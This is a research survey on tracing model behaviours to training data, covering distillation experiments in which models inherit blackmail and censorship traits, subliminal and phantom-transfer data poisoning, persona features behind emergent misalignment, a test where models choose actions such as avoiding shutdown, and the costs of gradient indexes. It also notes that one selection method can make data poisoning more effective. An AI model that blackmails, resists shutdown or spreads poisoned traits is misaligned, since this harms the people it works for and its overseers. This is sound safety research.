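Conmy, in *open distillation of hereditary traits 1*, reproduced the main result with public models. Gemma 4 31B blackmails in nearly every run of the same kind of scenario. A Nemotron model's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26% after he trained it on 20,000 of Gemma's answers. Deleting the 844 roleplay prompts from the training data left the rate at 26%, while keeping them but replacing Gemma's answers with those of a model that rarely blackmails lowered it to 8.7%.

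He also trained a small Llama model on answers by Qwen 3.5 9B, which often denies documented facts on topics that China censors. A filter found only four sensitive examples among the 20,000 training examples. With those four removed, Llama still denied about 35% of the facts, compared with 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers reduced this to around 5%.

A student model does not inherit every trait of its teacher. In Conmy's tests, a Qwen student did not learn to blackmail from Gemma. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American models on financial reasoning written by the heavily censored DeepSeek V4 Flash and found no increase in censorship. Their company, CTGT, released a finance model along with this result. Conmy's results and theirs can both be true, because Conmy used general prompts and a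 base model, while their work covered a narrow field.

### Subliminal learning

In these cases, the teacher's answers may still contain signs of the trait too faint for filters to catch. In *Subliminal Learning*, the data have no meaningful connection to the trait. A teacher that prefers owls generates sequences of numbers, and a student trained on them comes to prefer owls too. Misalignment can spread in the same way. The effect occurs only when teacher and student share the same base model, so Conmy largely ruled it out by choosing a teacher and student from different families.

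A judge would find no sign of a hidden trait in a list of numbers. Ranking the examples may not help either, because, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), any data generated by a teacher with the trait will carry it. The paper therefore looks for the trait in the student's parameters. It fine-tunes the same base model on several datasets from one teacher and extracts what the parameter changes have in common. If the changes for three tasks are (2, 1), (−3, 1) and (1, 1), the first number depends on the task and the second is shared, so the shared direction is (0, 1). This method can reveal that the teacher has a hidden trait, but it does not identify individual training examples.

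Random variation between training runs makes it even harder to attribute a behavior to individual examples. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models learned a preference for destructive actions from 1,200 records of a teacher model's work. After a language-model auditor removed one record, the average transfer over three runs rose from 35.5% to 41.8%. In one pair of runs, it rose from 8.8% to 27.8%. Someone who compared only that pair might have concluded that the deleted record had been suppressing the transfer.

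### Phantom Transfer and GhostBusters

In the Phantom Transfer experiments, a teacher model instructed to like something, such as the United Kingdom, answers ordinary prompts, and a filter removes open references to it from the answers. Student models trained on the filtered answers still come to like it, even when their base model differs from the teacher's. Conmy doubts that the filters are strict enough. They may let through associations, such as London with rain, which would leave signs of the trait in the data.

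*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) tests attribution on these datasets because each comes in a poisoned and a clean version. It introduces GradDiff, a method for identifying the hidden trait without knowing in advance what to look for.

The detailed figures here come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a satirical summary written by a language model, so readers should check them against the original post. The summary describes four traits, which are a liking for Ronald Reagan, Catholicism, Stalin or the UK. GradDiff labeled the data with themes that fit these traits, such as devotional language for Catholicism and British spelling for the UK. A competing activation-based method gave less clear labels.

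The researchers also looked for the examples that mattered most and retrained the student after replacing them with their clean versions. They used MAGIC, which replays the training run, and a new variant called SwapMagic, which is designed for replacements. After they replaced 1% of the poisoned examples, the rate at which the student mentioned the target changed as follows:

| Method for choosing the examples | Mention rate |
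|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| Random | 61% |
| Judge | 54% |
| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

If these figures are right, the more compute-intensive method clearly beats a judge in this case, and retraining confirms it. They also suggest that the signal is spread unevenly over the data, since a well-chosen 1% of the examples accounts for about half of the effect.

The method can be misused to make data poisoning more effective. When the researchers started from clean data and used SwapMagic to choose which half to replace with poisoned examples, the mention rate reached 66%, compared with 9% for MAGIC and 0% for random choices.

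According to Barlark, the researchers call Phantom Transfer an unrealistically favorable test and say their methods are slow and expensive. A developer whose model inherits a trait from a teacher seldom has a clean version of every answer to compare with. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student, so subliminal learning may explain part of the effect, and the results may not extend to students from another model family.

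## Tracing behaviors learned in pretraining

If a behavior comes from pretraining, as Rosser and Lee suspect many habits of AI assistants do, researchers have to search trillions of tokens instead of a million examples. They can score a sample of the pretraining text against a finished model, which needs no retraining. Or they can choose a kind of text in advance, remove it or add more of it, and pretrain a new model. Scoring can identify text that nobody suspected, but only retraining on changed data directly measures the text's effect.

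### Social reasoning in Olmo 3

In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of Dolma 3 support a model's ability to reason about people's feelings and intentions. They chose Olmo 3 7B because its training data are public. Influence estimates are useful here only if researchers can confirm that the model trained on the documents in question, as Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) explains.

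After deduplication, the corpus has about 1.26 billion documents. The researchers sorted them with WebOrganizer, which labels web pages by topic, such as literature, and by format, such as news article. Its 24 topics and 24 formats give 576 bins. The largest bin is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so the researchers drew up to 10,000 documents from each. The sample has 5.68 million documents and about 10.5 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of Dolma 3 Mix. Because of this sampling, a bin's score describes its typical document, not its total contribution to the model. A huge bin with a low average score could still have contributed more than a tiny bin with a high one.

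They used Bergson to compute TrackStar scores for each document on four tests. SocialIQA tests social reasoning, ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about school science, one part of MMLU tests knowledge of social science, and another tests knowledge of STEM subjects. If social reasoning depended mainly on knowing about social subjects, SocialIQA and the social science test should draw on similar bins.

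The researchers averaged the scores within each bin because the scores of single documents were too noisy to interpret. Suppose that scores within a bin have a standard deviation of 1 and that one bin's true average is 0.05 higher than another's. A random document from the higher bin would outscore one from the lower bin only 51.4% of the time. But the average score of 10,000 documents from either bin would have a standard error of 0.01, so the difference between the two averages would be about 3.5 standard errors.

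Averaging does not remove errors that affect a whole bin in the same way, such as those from a method that favors short texts. A later position paper, *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), adds that a broad bin can hide opposing effects and that the sum of documents' scores does not equal their effect as a group. Another source of error is the use of different models for the gradients: the base version of Olmo 3 7B for the documents and the Instruct version, which has different parameters, for the test questions.

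The table gives the main results from Matlin and colleagues. Bin scores are in standard deviations from the average bin, and the last column comes from the unlearning test described below.

| Test | Correlation with SocialIQA across the 576 bins | Score of the bin for literature in customer-support format | Extra accuracy lost after targeted unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | – | +16.00 | 1.60 points |
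| ARC-Challenge | 0.22 | −1.92 | −0.26 points |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.06 | −7.31 | 0.17 points |
| MMLU STEM | 0.09 | −5.75 | 0.20 points |

The other three tests had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with each other, so social science knowledge resembled STEM knowledge far more than social reasoning. Those three tests drew most on documentation, while SocialIQA drew on customer support, question-and-answer pages, literature and pages about social life. Creative writing was close to neutral for SocialIQA, so the pattern doesn't extend to every kind of storytelling.

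Literature in customer-support format, with a score of 16 standard deviations, accounts for about 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's scores. Based on the published numbers, SocialIQA's correlations with the other tests would be around 0.35 without this bin, so it would still stand out, but less sharply. The bin's pages average 245 words and are full of dialogue. They may help a model reason about people, or their gradients may simply resemble those of SocialIQA's questions, which are also short texts about people.

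The sign of a score can also depend on the analysis. For ARC-Challenge, the same bin scored −1.92 in the ordinary calculation and +6.0 in one that accounted for whether the model answered each question correctly.

Matlin and colleagues also found a sharper split between social and STEM topics for the two reasoning tests than for the two knowledge tests. The largest difference was 0.91 for reasoning and 0.63 for knowledge. Literature leaned most toward social reasoning. Travel and tourism leaned most toward science reasoning, slightly ahead of science and technology, which is hard to explain. Because there was only one test for each combination of subject and task, the split may also reflect peculiarities of the four tests.

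### Unlearning as a partial check

To test whether the high-scoring documents mattered, the researchers made Olmo 3 7B unlearn them by training a small set of added parameters. According to the project's data page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), they compared the damage from unlearning each topic's 200 highest-scoring documents with the damage from unlearning 1,000 random documents on the same topic. The 24 topics and three random seeds gave 72 comparisons per test.

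Unlearning the high-scoring documents lowered SocialIQA accuracy by a median of 1.6 points more than unlearning random documents, even though the random sets were five times as large. The difference was close to zero on the two MMLU tests, and unlearning the random documents lowered accuracy slightly more on ARC-Challenge. So the scores identified useful documents for one of the four tests.

Even for SocialIQA, the result does not show where the ability came from. A model that had never trained on those documents might have learned the same ability from other documents. The position paper by Matlin and colleagues cites studies in which unlearned behavior returned after training on independent facts, and recommends using unlearning only to screen candidates.

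Matlin and colleagues repeated the study on two other open models, Comma v0.1 7B and DCLM-Baseline-7B, each with its own corpus. They report that unlearning was again selective, but that the influential bins differed between corpora. The role of literature in social reasoning may therefore be specific to Dolma 3.

### Persona features and the web pages that activate them

The roots of emergent misalignment may also lie in pretraining. On one account, models learn from web text to represent villains and manipulators, and fine-tuning on flawed examples strengthens those representations. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for web pages that match them, using four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters:

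1. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and separately on good advice in the same field. After the harmful advice, 17% to 35% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.
2. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active in the misaligned version. From the largest changes, they chose about 30 features per model by hand, such as those for sarcasm or manipulation.
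3. They added each feature's direction to the internal vectors of a well-behaved model, a technique called steering. About a fifth of the chosen features made the model misaligned.
4. They ranked a million web pages by how strongly each page activated these features on average.

Steering gives good evidence that the features control the behavior. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one feature made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Features picked at random from the same lists had almost no effect. Strengthening a feature linked to the assistant's role had the opposite effect, cutting the misalignment of a fine-tuned Llama model from 22.9% to 1.7%.

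The pages that activated the features most strongly were about fictional villains, domination and coercive control, or had a mocking tone. They included first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes. A filter that removed the pages ranked highest by activation would delete victims' accounts along with villains' speeches.

To test whether such pages cause misalignment, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on them. They selected 1,000 pages for each of three features, used a language model to write a matching user prompt for each page, and cleaned up the text without changing its content or tone. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, from Gemma 3 27B, and 32% of that model's answers were incoherent. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen pages had much the same effect.

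GPT-4o mini then wrote new question-and-answer pairs based on the same pages. After training on these pairs, Gemma 3 27B gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, and fewer than 10% of its answers were incoherent. Training on pairs based on random pages produced 4.0% misaligned answers, so the subject matter contributed too. The synthetic pairs also worked across models, as Gemma 2 9B gave 10.8% misaligned answers after training on pairs made from pages that activated a feature of Gemma 3.

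The retrieved pages were relevant in that they activated the features, and training on the raw pages strengthened the intended feature in 21 of 23 cases. Yet training on the human-written text did not reliably make the models misaligned, so text can be relevant to a behavior without reliably causing it. The misalignment may depend on the structure of a direct answer or on the phrasing of a language model. These experiments cannot distinguish the two, but training on question-and-answer pairs written by people on the same subjects would help.

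The negative result does not rule out the web pages as a cause either, because fine-tuning a finished assistant on 1,000 pages is very different from pretraining on many such pages among trillions of tokens. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the persona may form in pretraining, and that the synthetic pairs only attach it to the assistant's role. Testing this by changing the pretraining data was beyond their budget.

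The million pages came from a web portion of Olmo 3's data. They were a stand-in, because the developers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma have not released their training data. Nobody outside those companies knows whether the models trained on any particular page, so the ranking shows what kind of text could have shaped the features.

### Influence over the course of pretraining

A ranking based on a finished model says little about when a kind of text mattered. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far each training example moved a model toward its own final parameters, $\theta^*$. If $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters before a training step and $\theta_{t+1}$ for those after it, the contribution of that step's batch is

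$$\lVert \theta^* - \theta_t \rVert^2 - \lVert \theta^* - \theta_{t+1} \rVert^2.$$

For example, a model with two parameters might start at (0, 0) and end at (10, 0). A first step to (1, 0) reduces the squared distance to the endpoint from 100 to 81, so it contributes 19. A first step to (0, 1) instead raises the squared distance to 101, so it contributes −1.

To divide a batch's contribution among its examples, the researchers write the whole update as $\Delta_t$ and the part due to example $k$ as $\Delta_{t,k}$. The example's share is then

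$$2\Delta_{t,k}^\top(\theta^* - \theta_t) - \Delta_{t,k}^\top \Delta_t,$$

and the shares add up to the total. An exact calculation needs the parameters at every step. Nishida and colleagues instead treated all the examples between two saved checkpoints as if the model had processed them at the earlier one.

Researchers applied the measure to 18 training runs of Pythia and PolyPythias, a set of repeat runs with different random seeds. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Until about step 70,000, at most around 1% of the examples pushed the model away from its final parameters, but near the end 8% to 10% did. Hard-to-predict text contributed most in the middle of training.

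The subjects of the most and least influential examples also changed during training. In the first half, computing and science were overrepresented among the least influential examples. Later, their share of the top contributors grew, while books and literature became more common among the examples that contributed least. The pattern was broadly the same for other model sizes and seeds.

This does not mean that the models learned literary skills before scientific ones, because distance between parameters does not measure behavior. When Nishida and colleagues instead measured influence on the loss for particular subjects, they did not consistently find the shift from literature to science.

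The early results are also the least certain. To check the approximation, the researchers retrained the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, over three stretches of the run and saved every step. The rank correlation between its estimates and the exact contributions was 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. The formula also assumes a simpler optimizer than the one used to train Pythia.

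Many developers already add more mathematics and code late in pretraining. Nishida and colleagues see their results as support for this practice, but they did not test it by training models on different schedules.

Some changes happen too quickly for published checkpoints to capture. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) studies one such change, the formation of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. Because Pythia's checkpoints were too far apart, the experiment used a newly trained 14-million-parameter model with a checkpoint every 100 steps. Influence rose suddenly between repeated tokens but not between other tokens.

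### Filtering dangerous knowledge

Retraining experiments start with a hypothesis about the data rather than a ranking. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology before pretraining would keep models from acquiring that knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each, including 50 billion in a mid-training stage.

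In the filter's first stage, Llama 3.3 70B listed key terms from 24,453 documents on risky areas of biology, and a program flagged every training document that contained at least two. In the second stage, a small classifier could examine the flagged documents and return harmless ones to the corpus. The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. The milder version used the classifier in mid-training and removed 4.96% of the documents there. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

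The researchers measured the effect of filtering with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge. Filtering reduced this proxy knowledge about as well as the best safeguards applied after training, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Filtering was also much harder to undo. Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with the other safeguards. Filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

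Because the models differed only in their data, the experiment shows that the knowledge came from the removed text. It does not show which of the removed documents mattered, but a developer who only wants to block the knowledge does not need to know.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests a filter that works on tokens instead of whole documents. It reports that filtering was ten times as robust to adversarial fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

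### Text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used the same approach to study dispositions. They asked whether models behave worse because the web is full of stories and articles about misbehaving AI. Their unfiltered baseline was a model from O'Brien and colleagues, and they trained three others of the same size on about 550 billion tokens:

- The filtered model trained without most text about AI. A blocklist removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including passages about fictional machines such as HAL 9000.
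- Another model trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents about AIs that choose a misaligned action. These made up about 1% of the tokens.
- The last model received the same amount of synthetic text about AIs that choose the aligned action.

The test presents an AI assistant with a situation and two actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the 4,174 questions. Of these, 2,671 were based on articles and similar sources, and for them the researchers also generated thousands of training documents about similar situations. The other 1,503 were based on textbooks, and the researchers generated no such documents for them. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

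| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding examples of good behavior helped much more. The benefit of these examples carried over to the textbook questions, so the model had not just memorized answers to particular situations. Adding text about misaligned AI did little harm, and that harm did not carry over to the textbook questions.

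The differences partly survived post-training. Given a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with added text about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Unexpectedly, the model with added text about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Adding the text about aligned AI only in mid-training achieved most of the benefit.

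These are the most direct results so far on whether text about AI shapes a model's behavior, but they have limits. The error bars cover different wordings of the prompt, so they do not show how much the results would vary between pretraining runs. The test also records only which of two written options a model picks, and a model might act differently when it carries out a long task.

### What attribution adds to retraining

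The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues measured the effect of removing texts from the training data. Grosse and colleagues did not run this kind of test on their ranking for the shutdown query, and the two studies used different models and measures of behavior. The experiment doesn't show which of the removed texts mattered, because the blocklist caught news and technical papers about AI as well as stories about evil machines. Attribution could rank these kinds of text by influence, and another training run could remove only the top group.

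However, a ranking would not have led Tice and colleagues to their largest improvement, because attribution can only score existing text and that improvement came from synthetic documents that were not in the corpus.

Attribution can also help researchers decide whether to target whole documents or individual tokens. The position paper by Matlin and colleagues reports that Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to trace toxic output in a 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Removing the top-ranked 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of them reduced it by 33% but noticeably damaged the model's general language ability. The document scores combined the influence of toxic passages with that of common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. When the researchers corrected for this and penalized only the worst 2% of tokens during pretraining, toxicity fell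 by a factor of 4 to 10 in models of up to 1 billion parameters. The tokens chosen with the small model also worked for the larger ones.

In this case, attribution led to a better intervention than removing whole documents, and retraining confirmed it. But the larger models were trained on the same corpus, so the result does not show that the method would find the right tokens in new text. A toxic-word classifier that needs little compute might also have done as well, once the compute used for the influence scores is included.

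Scoring does not always take less compute than retraining. Capability Provenance used about 37,000 processor-hours on H200s, including sorting the corpus and running the unlearning tests. Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 on H100s. Repeating the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B would take far more, because it trained on more than ten times as many tokens as their models. A gradient index can also be reused for many later questions about the same model, whereas retraining requires another run for each new hypothesis about the data. For a single hypothesis, though, a team with 37,000 hours might learn more by pretraining a smaller model twice, once with the suspect text and once without it.

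Matlin and colleagues propose a way to test whether attribution should guide pretraining decisions. Researchers would use attribution to identify a property of useful text, turn it into a rule for selecting data, and compare the rule with classifiers and other simple filters on a new corpus. Each method would get the same total computation, including, for attribution, the computation used to find the property. If the rules from attribution did not outperform the other filters, Matlin and colleagues would consider their case for using attribution to steer pretraining refuted.

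## What the infrastructure costs and which alignment questions repay it

The published indexes cover corpora of very different sizes, so their costs are hard to compare. OLMo 2's training data can serve as a common yardstick. Liu and colleagues counted 4.61 trillion tokens in 3.16 billion documents, and Ai2 already runs an exact-match index of the full dataset. No gradient index described so far comes close to that size. TrackStar's covers 160 billion tokens, about a thirtieth as many. The gradient figures below are therefore extrapolated from measurements on smaller datasets, assuming that index size and compute time grow in proportion to the amount of text.

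### Storage

At 7 bytes per token, a suffix-array index of the OLMo 2 data takes up about 32 TB. One machine could build it in about a week at the speed reported for RedPajama, or in a little over two weeks at the slower speed that Barmina and colleagues reported for Olmo 3's data. Ai2 serves its own index from two machines that share one set of disks.

The size of a gradient index depends on how much it stores per document. The table's figures for kilobytes (KB) per example are the total sizes Li and colleagues report for their fine-tuning datasets, divided by the number of examples. The last column scales up their query times on a server with one H200 processor. For the two text indexes, a query means counting one string of about 100 bytes.

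| Index of the OLMo 2 data | Stored | Total size | Storage per year | 1,000 queries on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram mini | 0.44 times the text | 8 TB | $2,000 | under an hour |
| Infini-gram | 7 bytes per token | 32 TB | $8,500 | under a minute |
| Representation similarity, 7B model | 8 KB per document | 26 TB | $7,000 | 3 hours |
| LoRIF, small index, 7B model | 39 KB per document | 125 TB | $33,000 | 14 hours |
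| LoRIF, small index, 70B model | 94 KB per document | 300 TB | $78,000 | 51 hours |
| LoRIF, large index, 7B model | 316 KB per document | 1,000 TB | $263,000 | 8 days |
| LoGra, 70B model | 510 KB per document | 1,600 TB | $430,000 | 10 days |
| LoGra, 7B model | 800 KB per document | 2,500 TB | $665,000 | 13 days |

LoGra's index is larger for the smaller model because Li and colleagues compressed the 70-billion-parameter model's gradients much more strongly.

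The yearly costs assume a storage price of about $0.03 per terabyte per hour, which Choe and colleagues gave in 2024. These costs are probably too low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that demand for AI hardware has pushed up the price of flash memory, and a frequently queried index needs faster disks than an archive does.

The table also assumes one gradient per document. The average document in the OLMo 2 data has about 1,460 tokens, whereas Li and colleagues cut their examples off at 1,024 or 512 tokens. Splitting the documents into 512-token passages would help a researcher find the relevant part of a long page but would make every gradient index almost three times as large.

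A small index is also less accurate. In one test on GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues kept the larger projection but left out the rank-1 compression. The LDS rose to 0.388, close to EK-FAC's 0.394, but the index took up 10.6 MB per example. At that rate, the OLMo 2 data would need about 34,000 TB, or almost $9 million a year in storage, and a 7-billion-parameter model has far larger gradients than GPT-2 small. The affordable options in the table therefore produce clearly worse rankings than the best methods can.

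An earlier estimate was in the same range. *Training Data Attribution (TDA)*, a 2024 report by Cheng, Bae and colleagues for the research group Convergence Analysis, assumed 60 billion training sequences with 16,384 numbers each and estimated about 1,000 TB. That allows only one byte per number. At the more usual two bytes, the total would be about 2,000 TB.

### The gradient pass

Before anyone can store gradients, a program has to compute them. Running a text through a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for each token, and computing the gradient takes about 4 more. For a 7-billion-parameter model and the whole OLMo 2 corpus, that makes

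$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (4.61 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.9 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations.}$$

An H100 can perform at most about $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If a program reaches 40% of that speed, the pass takes about 134,500 processor-hours. The 40% is an assumption, but it fits the one measurement available. Li and colleagues took about 68 hours to process 2.2 million examples of up to 1,024 tokens on one H200, which has the same peak speed as an H100. If all the examples were that long, their program ran at 39% of peak speed.

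H100 rental prices vary widely. SemiAnalysis tracks the price of one-year contracts, which rose almost 40% in five months. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), on the website of a company that rents out processors, gives an aggregator's median on-demand price. The Amazon price comes from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, since updated).

| Type of rental | Price per H100-hour | Cost of the pass |
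|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025 | $1.70 | $229,000 |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $316,000 |
| Median on demand, 2026 | $3.39 | $456,000 |
| Amazon, prepaid blocks of capacity | $5.97 | $803,000 |

The calculations below use $2.35. The cost grows with model size, so a pass with a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about $3.2 million. Using a 0.6-billion-parameter stand-in, the size Reddy and colleagues used to filter Tulu 3, would reduce the cost to $27,000, but the scores would then describe the stand-in rather than the larger model.

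An indexing pass for a 7-billion-parameter model would cost $316,000, so Liu and colleagues seem to overstate the difficulty when they call influence functions intractable for training data of trillions of tokens. Cheng and colleagues had already concluded in 2024 that attribution was no longer infeasible for a company with enough processors and disks. But the pass is only part of a project's cost. By the same arithmetic, the 10.5 billion tokens that Matlin and colleagues sampled from Dolma 3 would take about 300 processor-hours, while their whole study took 37,000. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. If an indexing project had the same proportions, its total budget would be about $1.8 million.

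### Storing gradients or recomputing them

Someone who stores no gradients has to repeat the pass for every new batch of queries. Let $C$ be the cost of a pass, $S$ the cost of a year's storage and $q$ the cost of searching the stored index for one batch. Over a year with $K$ batches, recomputing costs $KC$ and storing costs $C + S + Kq$. The two are equal at

$$K^* = \frac{C + S}{C - q}.$$

With a small LoRIF index for the 7-billion-parameter model, $C$ is $316,000, $S$ is $33,000 and $q$ is about $33, so $K^*$ is 1.1. It rises to 1.8 with LoRIF's large index and 3.1 with LoGra's. Storing therefore becomes cheaper at the second batch with either LoRIF index and at the fourth with LoGra's.

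The number of queries needed to break even depends on when researchers think of them. Grosse and colleagues showed that several hundred queries can share one pass over the training data, so a team that can write down all its questions in advance has no reason to store anything. A team that asks one question, reads the results and then asks another breaks even at its second query. Most investigations probably work this way, since a surprising document tends to raise a new question.

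The formula understates the work of recomputing, because it counts each repeated pass as equal to the pass that builds an index. On GPT-2 small, EK-FAC's repeated passes were so slow that LoRIF's larger index took less total time even for a single batch, at 6 hours compared with 27 for EK-FAC. For a few important questions about a small model, EK-FAC's better accuracy may still be worth the extra hours.

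Choosing between LoRIF and LoGra indexes involves a similar tradeoff. For OLMo-3-7B, LoRIF's larger index took about four hours longer to prepare than LoGra's but searched faster, making up the time after 46 batches of 1,000 queries. The larger of the two Apertus-70B indexes needed 295 batches. Few projects will run 295,000 queries, so the main reasons to prefer LoRIF there are its smaller storage and better scores.

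### Which tool each alignment question needs

An attribution tool is worth its cost if its answer could change what a developer does, someone can check that answer, many people reuse the index, and a retraining experiment would not answer the question at lower cost. The table applies these criteria to six questions.

| Question | Cheapest adequate tool | Would the answer change a decision? | Can researchers check it? | Reuse of the index | Would retraining cost less? |
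|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a safety test leak into the training data? | Text index | Yes: replace the leaked questions | Yes, by reading the matches | High | No |
| Did the model copy this passage? | Text index | Yes: remove the source or block the output | Partly: the text may have another source | High | No |
| Which fine-tuning examples are flawed? | Judge or classifier; gradients if the flaw is invisible | Yes: delete or relabel them | Yes, by retraining | Low, unless teams share a dataset | It costs little, so teams can do both |
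| Did the model inherit a hidden trait from its teacher? | Record of which model wrote the data, then retraining on replaced answers | Yes: change the teacher | Yes, by retraining | Low | Yes |
| Which pretraining text shaped a disposition? | Small models pretrained with and without the suspect text | Sometimes | Only by pretraining | High for one checkpoint, none for the next | Yes, for a few hypotheses |
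| Why did a closed model behave this way? | None for outsiders | Possibly | Not from outside | Only within the company | Outsiders cannot do it |

#### Leaked tests and copied text

Questions about test contamination most clearly justify the infrastructure. A test of 1,000 questions, cut into 40 pieces each, takes 40,000 lookups. At infini-gram's 20 milliseconds per lookup, that is about 13 minutes. Another test of the same size takes no longer, and a new model trained on the same corpus needs no new index. Xu and colleagues built on this by publishing a bulletin of contamination rates, adding new web crawls as they index them. Anyone can submit a benchmark for them to monitor. The search can miss reworded questions, so a test with no matches may still be contaminated.

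#### Flawed fine-tuning data

Retraining on fine-tuning data is cheap enough that researchers should try it before gradient-based attribution. By the arithmetic above, training an 8-billion-parameter model once on the 600 million tokens of Tulu 3 would take about 20 H100-hours, or $47. In Xiao and Aranguri's study, running a language-model judge over 378,000 preference pairs cost $500. To remove an unwanted behavior, a team can therefore have a judge rank the data, retrain without the worst examples, and compute gradients only if the behavior persists.

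Gradients can help when no example looks harmful, and sharing them makes them more useful. Reddy and colleagues released an online tool that lets others filter Tulu 3 with the stored scores. A team building a medical assistant, for instance, could remove only the examples whose closest unsafe answer is about endangering public health. Developers whose datasets share sources with Tulu 3 can check those parts without computing new gradients.

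#### Traits inherited from a teacher

A developer who discovers an inherited trait usually has to decide whether to keep using that teacher model. A record of which model wrote each answer, together with one retraining run on replaced answers, is enough to decide this. To find the individual examples that carry the trait, MAGIC needs three to five times the computation of the training run for each query, or roughly $140 to $235 for the run above. A research project can afford that, but few developers would learn anything they could act on, because deleting the top examples may leave the trait in place.

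#### Dispositions from pretraining

At pretraining scale, the order of the costs reverses. If a judge cost as much per document as it did per preference pair in Xiao and Aranguri's study, running it on all 3.16 billion OLMo 2 documents would cost about $4.2 million, more than ten times as much as a gradient pass. A small classifier like the one O'Brien and colleagues used is still cheap, but someone has to know what to look for.

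Retraining is another alternative to the gradient index. Each pretraining run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 H100-hours, or $47,000 at the same price. A gradient pass over the OLMo 2 data with a small LoRIF index costs $349,000 in its first year, enough for seven such runs. With one run as the baseline, a team could use the other six to measure how removing each of six kinds of suspect text changes the model.

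Researchers still have to pretrain a model to confirm a gradient index's ranking. The index is worth its cost only if it saves them about seven fruitless experiments or leads them to a kind of text they would never have suspected. Either could happen. Experiments on smaller models also cannot fully replace the index for someone studying one particular large model. Tice and colleagues' models trained on about 550 billion tokens, an eighth of the OLMo 2 data, and a disposition might arise differently in a longer run.

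The tail-patch score, measured after a single extra training step, is a weaker check on an index's rankings but takes less compute. On GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues found that methods with a higher LDS also had a higher tail-patch score, with representation similarity as the main exception. The evidence so far comes from this one small model, but if the result holds for larger models, the tail-patch score could at least weed out poor rankings before a pretraining run.

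#### Audits of closed models

Open indexes don't give outsiders access to a closed corpus, however much is spent on them. Cheng and colleagues suggest two partial solutions. A developer could allow attribution queries on selected training examples only, or return the names of the sources instead of the text. Both would protect the developer's data but leave the developer in control of what an auditor can find. An auditor would still need proof that the index covers the real training data, and methods for providing it are at an early stage.

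The table omits behavior learned through reinforcement learning because no tool is adequate for it yet. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argued that attribution could trace safety failures to specific training text, and listed the lack of any theoretically grounded method for reinforcement learning among the main gaps. This gap matters more now because developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

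### Who pays for it and who uses it

Much of the money comes from organizations that also want attribution for reasons other than alignment. Anthropic ran the largest study of influence functions, and Reddy and colleagues are affiliated with a data-curation company. Universities have contributed methods on much smaller budgets. Li and colleagues, from EPFL in Switzerland and two American universities, ran most of their experiments on a server with a single H200.

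The largest public contribution goes to the open models that the tools depend on. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced an award to Ai2 for fully open models and tools, with $75 million from NSF and $77 million from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Four universities take part, and the project's computing cluster began operating in May 2026. The early results that Ai2 lists are new models and training methods, such as a video model and a more data-efficient version of Olmo, but no attribution tools. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge direct NSF funding for infini-gram mini, which is part of the search infrastructure. The gradient pass over the OLMo 2 data would cost about 0.2% of the combined $152 million.

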